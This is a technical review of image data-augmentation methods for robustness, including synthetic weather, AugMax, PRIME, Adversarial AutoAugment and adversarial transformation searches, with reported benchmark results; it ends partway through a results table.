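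Image generators can add weather to clear photographs. CycleGAN, an older type, learns to translate clear images into foggy or rainy ones from two unmatched collections of photographs. Style transfer keeps an image's content but gives it the textures of another image. Newer editors follow written instructions, such as "add heavy rain and wet roads". Some generators also have an internal code that controls how the weather looks, and a worst-case method can search over it. However, a generator may add, remove or reshape objects, which can make the training labels wrong. If it paints over a pedestrian and the label stays, the model is trained to detect a person on empty road.

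### Results in real weather

*Structuring a Training Strategy to Robustify Perception Models with Realistic Image Augmentations* (Hammam, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest gain. Training a small version of DeepLabv3+ with synthetic rain raised its mIoU on ACDC's rain images from 0.374 to 0.536, but lowered it on clear Cityscapes images from 0.728 to 0.648.

Synthetic rain probably explains only part of those 16 points. The training data also included 300 ACDC images, and Hammam and colleagues don't say what weather they show or make clear whether the baseline model was trained on them too. Labelled ACDC images are very effective for training, and the rain images alone had raised another DeepLabv3+ model's score in fog by 19.5 points. The baseline was also weak compared with the standard DeepLabv3+ trained only on Cityscapes, which had scored 50.0 in ACDC's rain. The test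 used only 100 rain images.

The same team's object detection experiment is less impressive but easier to interpret. The best synthetic-rain training raised the detector's average precision on 1,000 real images tagged as rain from 22.1 to 23.9, but mirroring the training images without adding any rain raised it to 23.3. The best training also added 1.8 points on clear images, so the results give no evidence that the model learned anything specific to rain.

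Gupta and colleagues trained detectors on BDD100K and compared several kinds of synthetic weather on DAWN, a collection of severe-weather photographs. The table gives average precision. Every row below the first includes the colour changes, blur and mixup, which blends two training images.

| Training | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images, geometric changes only | 50.6 | 47.8 | 47.2 |
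| Plus colour changes, blur and mixup | 51.9 | 50.6 | 48.7 |
| Plus rule-based weather | 51.5 | 50.7 | 49.6 |
| Plus CycleGAN weather | 50.8 | 49.5 | 48.8 |
| Plus style-transfer weather | 52.1 | 51.2 | 49.8 |
| Plus real bad-weather images | 52.3 | 47.4 | 50.9 |

The generic changes give most of the gain in fog and rain and more than half of it in snow. Adding style transfer to them raises the score by only 0.2 to 1.1 points, and that may not be due to style transfer alone, since one of the paper's two descriptions of that training set also includes the rule-based images. CycleGAN images made the detector worse in fog and rain. Adding real bad-weather images lowered the score in rain by 3.2 points, perhaps because the rain in BDD100K's images is so mild. Each row comes from one training run, so any single difference could be due to chance.

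The comparison by Shapiro and colleagues is better controlled. They began with REIN, a segmentation model built on a large pretrained network, and trained it on Cityscapes and then on ACDC's clear images. This training had already exposed the model to ACDC's camera and Swiss roads, so differences in score come closer to isolating the effect of weather. They repeated each training run ten times and measured mIoU on ACDC's validation images.

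| Added to ACDC's clear images | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.5 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 77.0 | 78.6 |
| Rule-based weather | 83.3 | 79.5 | 60.6 | 77.8 | 78.2 |
| Rule-based and generated weather | 83.4 | 79.0 | 60.5 | 77.9 | 81.7 |
| Real bad-weather images | 85.5 | 82.4 | 62.1 | 82.5 | 78.8 |

Simple darkening gives about 65% of the benefit of real night images. Rule-based rain gives 23% of the benefit of real rain images, rule-based snow gives 15% of the benefit of real snow images, and rule-based fog gives none. The generated images, made with a driving simulator and two kinds of generator, add almost nothing in bad weather. They help in clear scenes, and that gain accounts for most of the lead in overall score that the paper reports for its full method.

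*Bridging the Generalization Gap in Adverse Weather Segmentation* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the amount of synthetic weather matters too. It describes an entry to a competition that provided real images of blur, darkness, snow, haze and glare for both training and testing. Adding synthetic versions of these conditions to half of the clean training images raised the validation score from 65.7 to 66.4, but adding them to all of the clean images lowered it to 64.5.

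Even the small gain is doubtful, because Xu and colleagues also attribute the rise from 65.7 to 66.4 to a change in the network, which left the test score at 59.9. They also matched the mix of synthetic conditions to their frequency in the test set, which an engineer preparing for unknown weather could not do. Consistency losses between clean and degraded images made their model worse, so the benefit of AugMix's extra loss on CIFAR-10-C may not carry over to segmentation in real weather.

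### Realism or variety

Synthetic weather might help because it looks like real weather, or simply because it makes the training images more varied. If realism is the reason, modern image editors should soon make older methods of synthesizing weather obsolete.

Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, added fog, rain, snow and night to 40 clear ACDC images with two rule-based libraries and four AI editors. Three AI models judged whether each result was convincing and kept the scene intact. They accepted 94.8% of the images from the best editor, Alibaba's Qwen, and 26.3% from the better library. For rain, they accepted 93.3% of Qwen's images, the same rate as for real photographs. No people checked these verdicts, and the strictest judge accepted far fewer synthetic images than the other two, so the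 ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than the percentages.

The rule-based libraries failed almost entirely because their images looked artificial. When Qwen or OpenAI's editor failed, the usual reason was that it had changed the scene. Such changes alone account for about 3% of all verdicts on Qwen's images and 11% of those on OpenAI's, and each could make a training label wrong. Ruck and colleagues did not train a model on any of the images.

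Their realism scores do not match the training benefits that Shapiro and colleagues found. The judges accepted over 60% of the rule-based fog images but only about 14% of the rule-based night images, yet rule-based training helped most at night and did nothing in fog. The two teams used different recipes, and the model's high starting score in fog left less room for improvement. Still, a model can evidently learn something useful about night from crudely darkened images that don't look realistic.

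Assion, Gressner and colleagues (2024) offer the most detailed evidence in *A-BDD*. They applied seven synthetic effects at five strengths to the same 1,820 clear BDD100K images, which kept the variety of street scenes constant. They then fine-tuned a segmentation model on each of the 35 resulting sets and tested it on real rain from ACDC.

| Synthetic effect | Average mIoU in real rain | Range over five strengths |
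|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.7 | |
| Rain streaks | 51.8 | 51.4–52.1 |
| Wet street and lens droplets | 51.1 | 50.7–51.6 |
| Sun glare and shadows | 51.0 | 50.7–51.3 |
| Overcast sky | 50.9 | 50.3–51.2 |
| Puddles | 50.7 | 50.4–50.8 |
| Dense fog | 50.2 | 49.3–50.7 |
| All rain effects combined, with fog | 49.9 | 48.4–50.8 |

Adding sun glare to the training images improved performance in rain about as much as adding wet streets, and the most complete imitation of rain ranked last. The differences are small, and the scores are somewhat inflated because Assion and colleagues chose the best of 30 training stages by its score on the test photographs. Even so, 18 of their 50 models, including 15 trained on images from an open-source library, scored below the starting model. They did not train a model further on the 1,820 unaltered images, so the small gain from sun glare may come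 from extra training and the choice of stage.

Assion and colleagues conclude that realism matters. They compared each of 35 synthetic sets with ACDC's rain photographs using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much two sets of images differ in their features in a pretrained classifier. Smaller distances tended to go with higher scores, with a correlation of −0.77.

That correlation seems to come mostly from the strongest effects. Heavy fog and heavy combined rain are both far from the real photographs and bad for the model. Among the 26 sets with a distance below 130, the correlation in the published figures is about +0.2, so the more realistic sets did no better. These sets cover a narrow range of distances, which could hide a weak relationship. Still, the result fits the advice to avoid extreme effects at least as well as the advice to make the images realistic.

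Real rain or snow images can prepare a detector for fog better than real fog images, even though the fog images are as realistic as training images can be. Shapiro and colleagues trained object detectors on ACDC's clear images plus real images of one other condition. Average precision in fog was 44.6 with added fog images, 51.1 with rain images and 51.4 with snow images. For rain, snow and night, images of the condition itself worked best.

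The likely reason is that ACDC's fog scenes contain fewer of the difficult kinds of object, so a detector may learn less from them. The result does not hold for segmentation, where Sakaridis and colleagues had found that training on fog images gave better performance in fog than training on rain images. But the detection result does show that the content of the training scenes can matter more than whether their weather matches the test.

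Overall, the evidence favors variety over realism. Generic changes gave most of the benefit in two of Gupta and colleagues' three conditions, and random chains gave most of AugMix's benefit, although the AugMix result comes from programmed damage. The 2017 fog experiment is the cleanest test of realism because it changed only the quality of the fog, and it found a difference of 1.6 points on 101 photographs. Realism may still matter more for rain and snow, where rule-based recipes provide little of the benefit that real images do. Testing this would require training two models on the same scenes, one with rule-based rain and the other with rain from a 2026-quality editor, using equal numbers of images and equally varied settings.

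The harm from extreme effects is a particular concern for worst-case augmentation, because a search for the highest loss would probably choose the highest strength. Combined rain lowered the model's score by 2.3 points at its highest strength but did not lower it at its lowest.

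## AugMax: choosing the mixture that raises the loss

AugMax is the worst-case version of AugMix. Like AugMix, it picks operations and their strengths at random, but it then searches for the blending proportions, and only those, that raise the loss. It beats AugMix on synthetic image corruptions by up to about three points on small images and by less than one on ImageNet. Part of that lead comes from a change to the network, not from the search.

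### What the search controls

AugMax begins as AugMix does, with several random chains of operations applied to the same photograph. AugMix then draws the blending weights $w_i$ and the original's share $m$ at random, whereas AugMax looks for the values that raise the loss. With $\theta$ for the model's own weights and $c_i(x)$ for the result of chain $i$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\max_{m,\,w}\;\ell\Big(m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{b}w_i\,c_i(x),\;y;\;\theta\Big)\Big]$$

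where $m$ lies between 0 and 1, and the $b$ blending weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The formula contains both an average and a maximum, so AugMax is a hybrid of the random and worst-case objectives. If the random draw supplies three mild chains, the search has only mild material to work with.

This division also lets the search run with little compute. Some operations, such as posterizing, change an image in jumps and have no useful gradient. AugMax doesn't need one, because the chains have produced their images before the search starts, and the blend changes smoothly with $m$ and $w$.

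The weights must keep adding up to 1, which is awkward when a program adjusts them one at a time. Wang and colleagues therefore give each chain an unrestricted number $p_i$ and compute the weights with the softmax function:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{p_i}}{\sum_j e^{p_j}}$$

The search starts from random values of $m$ and $p$ and moves each by 0.1 per step in the direction that raises the loss, using only the sign of the gradient. If a step takes $m$ below 0 or above 1, the search resets it to 0 or 1, whichever it passed. It doesn't need to limit $p$, because any values of $p$ produce valid weights.

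### One step with two chains

Suppose that there are two chains and both $p_1$ and $p_2$ are 0, so each chain has a weight of 0.5. Suppose also that the loss would rise at a rate of 2.0 per unit of extra weight on the first chain and 0.5 per unit on the second (the numbers are invented). More of either chain would raise the loss, but they cannot both gain weight. The softmax takes care of this, because its gradient compares each chain with the weighted average:

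$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p_i}=w_i\Big(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_i}-\sum_j w_j\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j}\Big)$$

The average rate is 1.25. The gradient is 0.5 × (2.0 − 1.25) = 0.375 for $p_1$ and 0.5 × (0.5 − 1.25) = −0.375 for $p_2$. The update uses only the signs, so $p_1$ becomes 0.1 and $p_2$ becomes −0.1. The new weights are 0.55 and 0.45, and the loss rises by about 2.0 × 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075.

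The same step also changes $m$. If the loss falls as the share of the original image grows, $m$ drops by 0.1, for example from 0.6 to 0.5.

Five steps in the same direction would bring the first chain's weight to 0.73, and ten would bring it to 0.88. The search therefore cannot go very far from its random starting point, which preserves some of AugMix's variety. The step limit is slightly unclear, because the paper's main text allows up to five steps on ImageNet and ten on the smaller datasets, but the appendix gives five for all of them. The code that Wang and colleagues released is also inconsistent: its CIFAR commands set ten steps, but the file name of an example model contains a five.

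### Stopping at the first mistake

Most searches end before the step limit. After each step, the program checks whether the model misclassifies the blended image, and by default it stops at the first mistake. If the model never makes one, the search uses all its steps.

With two classes, for instance, a model is wrong once its loss passes 0.69, where it gives each class a probability of one half. If successive steps take the loss from 0.4 to 0.6, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.5, AugMax trains on the image with a loss of 0.8, the first one the model gets wrong. This image is hard, but usually not the hardest one AugMax could reach, so the term "worst-case" fits the objective better than the training images.

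The early stop comes from Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), who studied pixel-level attacks in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*. They observed that a full search can push an altered image well past the boundary between two classes, so that the model has to fit it in a region where the other class's ordinary images lie. They instead looked for the altered image with the lowest loss among those the model confidently gets wrong, and approximated it by ending the search soon after the first mistake. This improved accuracy on clean images and kept robustness to attacks competitive. The attacks also get stronger as the model improves, because the search takes more steps to reach a mistake.

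Stopping AugMax's search early may also help preserve the blending that keeps AugMix's images recognisable. If the loss were a convex function of the pixels, its maximum over all possible blends would always be at a corner, meaning the original image or a single unblended chain. Networks do not have convex losses, but a thorough search might still put most of the weight on the most damaging chain.

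### Two kinds of normalization

Wang and colleagues found that the wide variation in AugMax's images makes training harder, and they changed the network's normalization layers to compensate. Batch normalization, the usual method, takes each channel of a layer's output, subtracts the channel's mean over the current batch of images and divides by its standard deviation. This works poorly when a batch mixes two very different groups. If a channel averages 2 on clean images and 6 on altered ones, the shared mean is 4, and neither group ends up centred on zero.

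Dual batch normalization (DuBN) keeps separate statistics for clean and altered images. However, AugMax's altered images also differ greatly from one another, since each has its own chains and mixture. Instance normalization handles this variation by computing the mean and standard deviation from the pixels of one image at a time. The full module, DuBIN (Dual-Batch-and-Instance Normalization), sends some channels through instance normalization and the others through DuBN.

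Instance normalization could help with haze and low contrast regardless of the training images. If contrast shrinks and brightness shifts uniformly across an image, the first layer's outputs also shrink and shift uniformly, and instance normalization removes nearly all of the change. On a real foggy street, the loss of contrast depends on distance, so the correction would be only partial. A gain can be credited to AugMax's search only if the AugMix model used for comparison has the same normalization layers.

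The training loss differs from AugMix's as well. For a photograph $x$ and its altered copy $x^*$, AugMax minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ell(x^*,y)+\ell(x,y)\big]+\lambda\,L_c(x,x^*)$$

where $L_c$ penalizes different predictions for the two images. AugMax therefore trains the model to give the correct label to the altered copy directly, whereas AugMix applies the label only to the original.

### Results on programmed damage

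AugMax improves on the best earlier methods by up to 3.03 points on CIFAR-10-C, 3.49 on CIFAR-100-C, 1.82 on Tiny ImageNet-C and 0.71 on ImageNet-C. CIFAR-100-C has small images from 100 classes, and Tiny ImageNet-C is a reduced version of ImageNet-C. A given network may gain much less. On ImageNet-C, AugMax with DuBIN reaches 35.01% accuracy and AugMix reaches 34.58%, a difference of 0.43 points.

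Software generates the corruptions in all four benchmarks. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) describes a newer benchmark, ImageNet-3DCC, whose fog accounts for the scene's geometry. The AugMax paper also tests the method on other kinds of shift, but none of its test sets consists of photographs taken in real weather.

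### How much of the lead comes from the search

The most informative ablation (an experiment that removes or swaps one part of a method) gives AugMix the same normalization layers as AugMax. It uses WRN40-2, a fairly small Wide ResNet, on CIFAR-10-C.

| Normalization for AugMax | Normalization for AugMix | AugMax's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| DuBIN | ordinary | 1.66 |
| DuBIN | DuBIN | 0.93 |
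| DuBN | DuBN | 0.49 |

The first row is the headline comparison for this network. Giving AugMix the same layers removes 0.73 points, or 44% of the lead. The remaining 0.93 points are the better estimate of what the search adds. With accuracy near 90%, that is roughly a tenth of the errors, a real improvement if it holds up over repeated training runs.

The last row supports the reasoning behind DuBIN. AugMax's lead is nearly twice as large when both methods have instance normalization as when both have only DuBN, so instance normalization seems to help more with AugMax's images than with AugMix's. The size of the "adversarial gain" therefore depends on the network, and an engineer who added AugMax to a network with other normalization layers might not gain 0.93 points.

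Even the matched rows may not isolate the effect of the search. If the AugMix runs kept their published loss, the two methods also differed in whether they used a label for the altered copy. The search may also raise severity by reducing $m$, the original image's share of the blend. That share averages 50% in AugMix, and would average 12.5% if AugMax lowered it at all five steps. The early stop makes the true change smaller, but a random method could produce the same change by drawing lower values of $m$.

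The search for harder images also soon stops helping. When Wang and colleagues let it continue longer after the first mistake, accuracy fell from 90.67 to 90.38 and then to 90.21. The total drop of 0.46 points is about half of AugMax's matched lead. The differences are small, but they go in the direction Zhang and colleagues would predict, whereas accuracy would have risen if harder images were always better.

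### Searching over the operations' strengths

Two other variants search over the operation strengths that AugMax sets at random, such as the angle of a rotation or the length of a shift. AdvMix chooses the operations and the blend at random, as AugMix does. It then draws five sets of strengths and trains on the set with the highest loss, which is worst-of-$k$ selection with $k=5$. AdvMax chooses strengths the same way, but also searches for the worst blend and adds StAdv, a separate attack that warps the image. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100-C.

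| Method | Strengths | Blend | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | random | random | 62.67 |
| AugMax with DuBIN | random | searched | 64.02 |
| AdvMix | worst of five | random | 56.89 |
| AdvMax | worst of five, plus StAdv | searched | 38.65 |

AdvMax's large drop to 38.65 is hard to interpret because AdvMax introduced the warping attack together with the other changes. AdvMix, which chooses the worst of only five random settings, is the cleaner test. It scored 5.78 points lower than AugMix, a drop more than four times as large as AugMax's gain in the same table.

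This is probably because the worst of five draws is usually a strong one. If an operation's strength is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and the loss always rises with strength, one random draw averages 0.5 and the worst of five averages 0.83. On images only 32 pixels wide, operations near full strength may destroy much of what identifies the object. AdvMix also has no early stop, so it can choose a much harsher setting than is needed to fool the model.

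AdvMix is a closer analogy for weather than AugMax. Fog density is the strength of one operation, so a search for the worst fog is much more like AdvMix's search than AugMax's search over blends. AugMax's success is therefore only weak support for a worst-fog search, and AdvMix's result is a reason for caution. Such a search might still work if the allowed range were narrower or the search stopped early.

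AugMax's score also varies for reasons unrelated to the search. The table gives it 64.02 with a ResNet18, but elsewhere the paper reports 65.75 for the same method, network and test set. That 1.73-point gap is larger than AugMax's 1.35-point lead over AugMix in the table. The two scores may come from different values of the consistency weight $\lambda$. The released code sets it to 10 for the CIFAR datasets and Tiny ImageNet and to 12 for ImageNet, but to 1 for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100.

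### Training time

On ImageNet, one pass through the training images (an epoch) takes 3,622 seconds with AugMix and 5,264 with AugMax and DuBIN, which is 45% longer. The increase is modest given that AugMax may run the network several extra times per image. The early stop avoids many of those runs, and AugMax's loss uses only two images per example, while AugMix's uses three.

The released ImageNet command trains for 90 epochs, which at these speeds takes about 91 hours for AugMix and 132 for AugMax. AugMix could complete about 131 epochs in AugMax's time, so a comparison at equal training time would have to give it the extra 41 epochs or a larger network. The gap is only 0.43 points, but whether either change would close it is an open question.

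In *PRIME*, Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021) consider complex methods such as AugMax impractical for large-scale tasks. That seems too harsh on AugMax, given these training times. A better argument against it is that their own method gets more out of random augmentation.

### Are diversity and hardness complementary?

AugMax is meant to combine the diversity of AugMix with the hardness of pixel-level attacks, which the AugMax paper treats as complementary. In the matched comparisons, adding moderate hardness to AugMix's random chains helped by 0.49 to 0.93 points, which offers some support for this view. But AdvMix kept the random operations and the random blend and still did worse than AugMix, so diversity does not make every kind of hardness useful.

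However, "complementary" is a stronger claim than "both help", because it suggests that hard images help more when the alterations are varied. Testing this takes four training runs, one for each combination of blend (random or searched) and set of operations (narrow or wide). The ablations above all use AugMix's set of operations, so they cannot show whether the search would have helped more or less with a different set.

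Cho and Chunara (2025), in *Dealing with the Evil Twins*, see a conflict between the two properties. They measure diversity by the entropy of the choice among $n$ transformations,

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(T_i)\log P(T_i)$$

where $P(T_i)$ is the probability of choosing transformation $T_i$. Entropy is highest when all the choices are equally likely, so any method that prefers some transformations because of their loss has less of it. With three transformations, equal draws have an entropy of 1.10, while probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 bring it down to 0.80.

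The mathematics is right, but it applies only partly to AugMax, which still draws its operations at random and loses variety only in how it blends them. Entropy also doesn't measure how different the images look, so three nearly identical blurs have the same entropy as a blur, a rotation and a colour change.

Cho and Chunara also propose that random augmentation underperforms because alterations that pull the model's weights in opposite directions make it forget what it has learned. They trained a model on handwritten digits rotated by 45 degrees, then retrained it on digits at another angle. Its accuracy on the first set was still 92% when the angles were 30 degrees apart, but only 25% when they were 90 degrees apart. This is an extreme case, because the model saw the two rotations one after the other, whereas ordinary random augmentation keeps mixing them.

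Their remedy is to average the weights that have changed most with a copy saved some steps earlier. They tested it on models trained on photographs and evaluated on paintings, cartoons and sketches. RandAugment alone had an average accuracy of 49.5%, slightly below two adversarial methods at 50.9% and 51.0%. Adding weight averaging raised this to 58.4% without any search for hard images, though the comparison is uneven because the adversarial methods did not use the same averaging. DuBIN may work for a related reason, since it also helps a network handle altered images that conflict with one another.

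PRIME improves on AugMix by using a wider random scheme. It keeps AugMix's way of blending chains but replaces the list of operations with three broad families: random filters, smooth random displacements of the pixels, and random colour mappings. Each family is as varied as possible for a given strength and smoothness. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100-C, PRIME reaches 68.2% accuracy, compared with 64.9% for AugMix. This gain of 3.3 points is nearly as large as AugMax's best gain on that benchmark, and training takes only 6% longer than AugMix on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. On full ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50 reaches 55.0% with PRIME and 48.3% with AugMix, even though PRIME does not use the consistency loss.

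Modas and colleagues did not compare PRIME directly with AugMax. The two papers' absolute scores are not comparable either, because their AugMix baselines differ by more than two points on CIFAR-100-C.

PRIME probably does better largely because its images resemble the test images, as Mintun and colleagues' work would suggest. Measured in a pretrained network's features, the closest of 100 PRIME images was on average less than half as far from an ImageNet-C image as the closest of 100 AugMix images. PRIME also helped much more on noise than on programmed weather. On the 100-class subset, without the consistency loss, it raised accuracy from 27.3 to 78.8 on noise but only from 54.8 to 66.0 on weather. Random filters alone reached 66.6 on weather, so the other two families added nothing there.

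More recent records on these benchmarks also came without a search for hard images. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) report 93.54 on CIFAR-10-C and 74.9 on CIFAR-100-C. They trained on a mixture of original and computer-generated images, restyled some of them to look like paintings, and added simple random alterations. They say the previous leaders on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, used only rule-based augmentation.

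In their experiments on a single network, AugMix scored 86.57 on CIFAR-10-C, TrivialAugment 87.10, and TrivialAugment with random erasing and noise 91.71. Random erasing blanks out part of an image, and the added noise was of types not in the test set. The broader set of random alterations therefore scored about five points higher than AugMix, several times the 0.93 points that AugMax's search added on the same benchmark with a different network.

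## Adversarial augmentation policies

An augmentation policy is a rule for choosing operations and their magnitudes (strengths) for a whole batch or dataset, whereas AugMax searches for a hard blend of each image separately. A policy is adversarial if it is chosen to raise the model's average loss. One adversarial policy beat random policies by about one point on clean ImageNet photographs. But random augmentation has remained competitive with an optimal adversary, so the benefit probably doesn't come from making the policy as hard as possible.

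### One rule for many images

Suppose that a model has these losses on two altered photographs (the numbers are invented).

| | Darkened | Blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Photograph B | 0.3 | 1.5 |

A search that treats each photograph separately darkens A and blurs B, for an average loss of 1.75. A policy that must apply one alteration to both darkens them, for an average of 1.15. If $\tau$ is an alteration, then

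$$\max_{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(\tau(x),y)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\tau}\,\ell(\tau(x),y)\Big]$$

so the worst policy is never harder on average than the worst alteration of each image. A policy can also be cheaper, because one search serves many images.

A policy that applies the same augmentation settings to every image seems to suit weather, since fog or darkness usually lasts for a whole drive. However, a single fog density can leave a narrow street difficult but readable while hiding almost everything on an open highway.

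### The controller in Adversarial AutoAugment

*Adversarial AutoAugment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) replaces AutoAugment's search for a helpful policy with a search for a hard one. Each policy has five sub-policies, one of which is picked at random for each image. Each sub-policy applies two operations in order. There are 16 operations to choose from, including rotation, shifting, and changes of brightness and contrast, with ten magnitudes each. Each of the ten operations in a policy therefore has 160 options, which gives about $10^{22}$ possible policies.

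A second neural network, the controller, generates the policies. It is a recurrent network, which produces a sequence one item at a time, with each item depending on the earlier ones. Each policy requires 20 choices, the type and magnitude of each of its ten operations. The controller outputs probabilities for these choices and the program samples from them, so two policies from the same controller usually differ.

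One epoch of training goes like this:

1. The controller draws eight policies.
2. For each batch of images, the program makes eight altered copies, one with each policy, and trains the classifier on all eight together.
3. The program averages the classifier's loss under each policy over the whole epoch, then normalizes the eight averages against one another.
4. It updates the controller to make the policies with high losses more likely.

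The last step cannot follow the gradient of the loss back to the controller, because the choice of an operation is discrete and some operations have no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues therefore used REINFORCE, an algorithm from reinforcement learning that needs only a reward for each draw. Here the reward is the classifier's loss. If $\phi$ stands for the controller's weights, $p_m$ for the probability it gave to policy $m$, and $\tilde L_m$ for that policy's normalized loss, the update is

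$$\phi\;\leftarrow\;\phi+\eta\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\tilde L_m\,\nabla_\phi\log p_m$$

where $M$ is 8 and $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient of $\log p_m$ points in the direction that makes policy $m$ more likely, and the sign of $\tilde L_m$ decides whether the controller moves that way or the opposite way.

For example, suppose there are only two policies, with average losses of 1.2 and 0.8. If normalizing means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, the losses become +1 and −1, so the first policy becomes more likely and the second less likely. Losses of 2.2 and 1.8 would lead to the same update, so the controller learns only which policies are harder than the others in the same epoch.

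The controller gets little feedback. Training on ImageNet lasts 120 epochs, so the controller tries 960 policies and gets 120 updates. It can learn which operations and magnitudes tend to be hard, but it has almost no chance of finding the hardest combination among $10^{22}$. Zhang and colleagues kept all magnitudes in a moderate range and added a small term to the controller's training objective to keep it from settling on a few choices too early. High magnitudes became more common during training, but low ones still made up a considerable share at the end.

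### One point on clean ImageNet

*Adversarial AutoAugment* includes a control with random policies, which makes it more informative than most papers on learned augmentation. The table shows ResNet-50 error rates on ImageNet.

| Policy | Copies per image | Learning-rate schedule | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cropping and mirroring | 1 | step | 23.69 |
| Standard cropping and mirroring | 8 | cosine | 22.70 |
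| Random | 8 | cosine | 21.68 |
| Adversarial | 8 | cosine | 20.60 |

The full method lowers the error by 3.09 points. Adversarial choice accounts for 1.08 of those points, or about a third, and random policies contribute almost as much. The first 0.99 points come from using eight copies, although the learning-rate schedule changed in the same step and may account for some of that gain.

The 1.08-point difference is unlikely to be noise, since the adversarial result is the mean of five runs with a spread of 0.15. But the last two rows don't isolate the effect of targeting the model's weaknesses. The controller shifted towards high magnitudes during training, while random policies presumably did not, so adversarial training probably also altered the images more severely.

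The paper reports a twelvefold saving in computation over AutoAugment, from 15,160 to 1,280 GPU-hours, but AutoAugment's search is unusually compute-intensive. An ordinary ResNet-50 training run took 160 GPU-hours, so the eight copies make the method use eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

All of these results are for clean images, so they are not direct evidence about weather, and there is reason to doubt they would carry over. On ImageNet, the controller tended to select geometric operations such as shifting, shearing and rotating, whereas AutoAugment mostly selected colour operations. If augmentations help most against corruptions that resemble them, as Mintun and colleagues propose, a mostly geometric policy should do little for fog or darkness. An engineer could avoid this by giving the controller only weather operations.

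### The exact worst policy

If the controller helps because it finds hard policies, a better search should help more. Blaas, Suau and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations* by comparing random augmentation with an optimal adversarial approach. They wanted to explain why RandAugment had outperformed the more sophisticated policies, with only Adversarial AutoAugment beating it. Random augmentation remained competitive in their comparison, so even an optimal adversary had no clear advantage.

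One possible reason is that the hardest policy lacks variety. In Adversarial AutoAugment, each image gets one of five sub-policies at random, so a policy's expected loss is the average of its five sub-policies' losses. That average cannot exceed the loss of the hardest sub-policy, so the hardest policy, if repeats are allowed, is that sub-policy repeated five times. This also makes an exact search more practical, because it only has to rank the $160^2$, or 25,600, different sub-policies instead of all $10^{22}$ policies.

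Blaas and colleagues conjecture that Adversarial AutoAugment works because its controller is random enough to produce a mild curriculum, meaning training that starts with easy examples and moves on to harder ones. An untrained controller draws policies nearly at random, and its slow updates gradually make hard policies more common. An exact adversary would choose the hardest policy in the first epoch.

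One experiment by Zhang and colleagues fits this explanation. They recorded the changing policies from the ResNet-50 run and replayed them while training other networks. A replayed policy can't respond to the new network's weaknesses, but it preserves the gradual rise in difficulty. On ImageNet, replay raised the error only from 20.00 to 20.20 for a close relative of ResNet-50 and from 18.68 to 19.05 for the larger ResNet-200. Both increases are well below the 1.08-point improvement from adversarial choice on ResNet-50. Replay worked less well across datasets. The error on CIFAR-100 rose from 15.49 to 16.48, which was still better than AutoAugment's 17.09.

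However, Blaas and colleagues found that random augmentation was also competitive with simple curricula, which weakens the curriculum explanation. If a gradual rise in difficulty were enough, those curricula should have clearly beaten random policies. The controller's schedule might be better than the ones they tried, or its advantage might be variety, since it supplies eight different policies in every epoch.

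A more direct test would use random policies whose magnitudes follow the same distribution as the controller's in each epoch. If these policies also reached an error of 20.60 on ImageNet, the adversary would be unnecessary, whereas an error near 21.68 would show that the choice of operations matters.

### A growing list of damaging changes

Volpi and Murino (2019), in *Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, obtained clearer gains over random augmentation, at least on digits, with an adversarial search that keeps the transformations it found earlier. The search looks for a tuple, a short sequence of colour changes, that lowers a model's accuracy as much as possible when applied to a whole set of images. The changes include brightness, contrast, sharpness and the strength of the red, green and blue channels. For handwritten digits, a tuple has three changes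 chosen from 211 settings, which allows about 9.4 million tuples. For street images, it has five changes chosen from 190 settings, which allows about 250 billion.

They used two search methods, neither of which needs gradients. Random search draws many tuples, measures the model's accuracy under each and keeps the worst. Evolutionary search starts with ten random tuples and repeatedly replaces them with a new generation:

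1. It selects tuples for reuse, favouring those with the lowest accuracy.
2. It cuts pairs of selected tuples at the same point and swaps the ends. For instance, "darken, add red, sharpen" and "brighten, add blue, reduce contrast" could become "darken, add blue, reduce contrast" and "brighten, add red, sharpen".
3. It replaces each change in the new tuples with a random one, with a probability of 10%.

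A small network classified 99.3% of clean MNIST digits correctly, but its accuracy fell to 16.0% under the worst of 10,000 randomly drawn augmentation tuples. Evolutionary search lowered it to 12.2% in the worst of six runs, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Each run used only 1,000 evaluations.

To train a more robust model, Volpi and Murino begin with a list that contains only "no change". They train for a while with alterations drawn at random from the list, search for the tuple that most harms the current model's performance, add it to the list, and repeat. Old tuples stay on the list, so the model keeps training on them. After 100 searches, each entry has about a 1% chance of being drawn for a given training image. The search that builds the list is adversarial, but drawing from it at random keeps the model from training on one hard alteration over and over.

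The control draws tuples at random from all possible tuples. On digits, it is well matched because every model gets one million weight updates and only the searches take extra computation. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over six training runs. All models learned only from MNIST.

| Test images | No augmentation | Random tuples | List from random search | List from evolutionary search |
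|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, worst tuple from evolutionary search | 12.2 | 92.7 | 97.9 | 97.7 |
| MNIST, random hue shifts | 97.9 | 98.5 | 97.4 | 97.1 |
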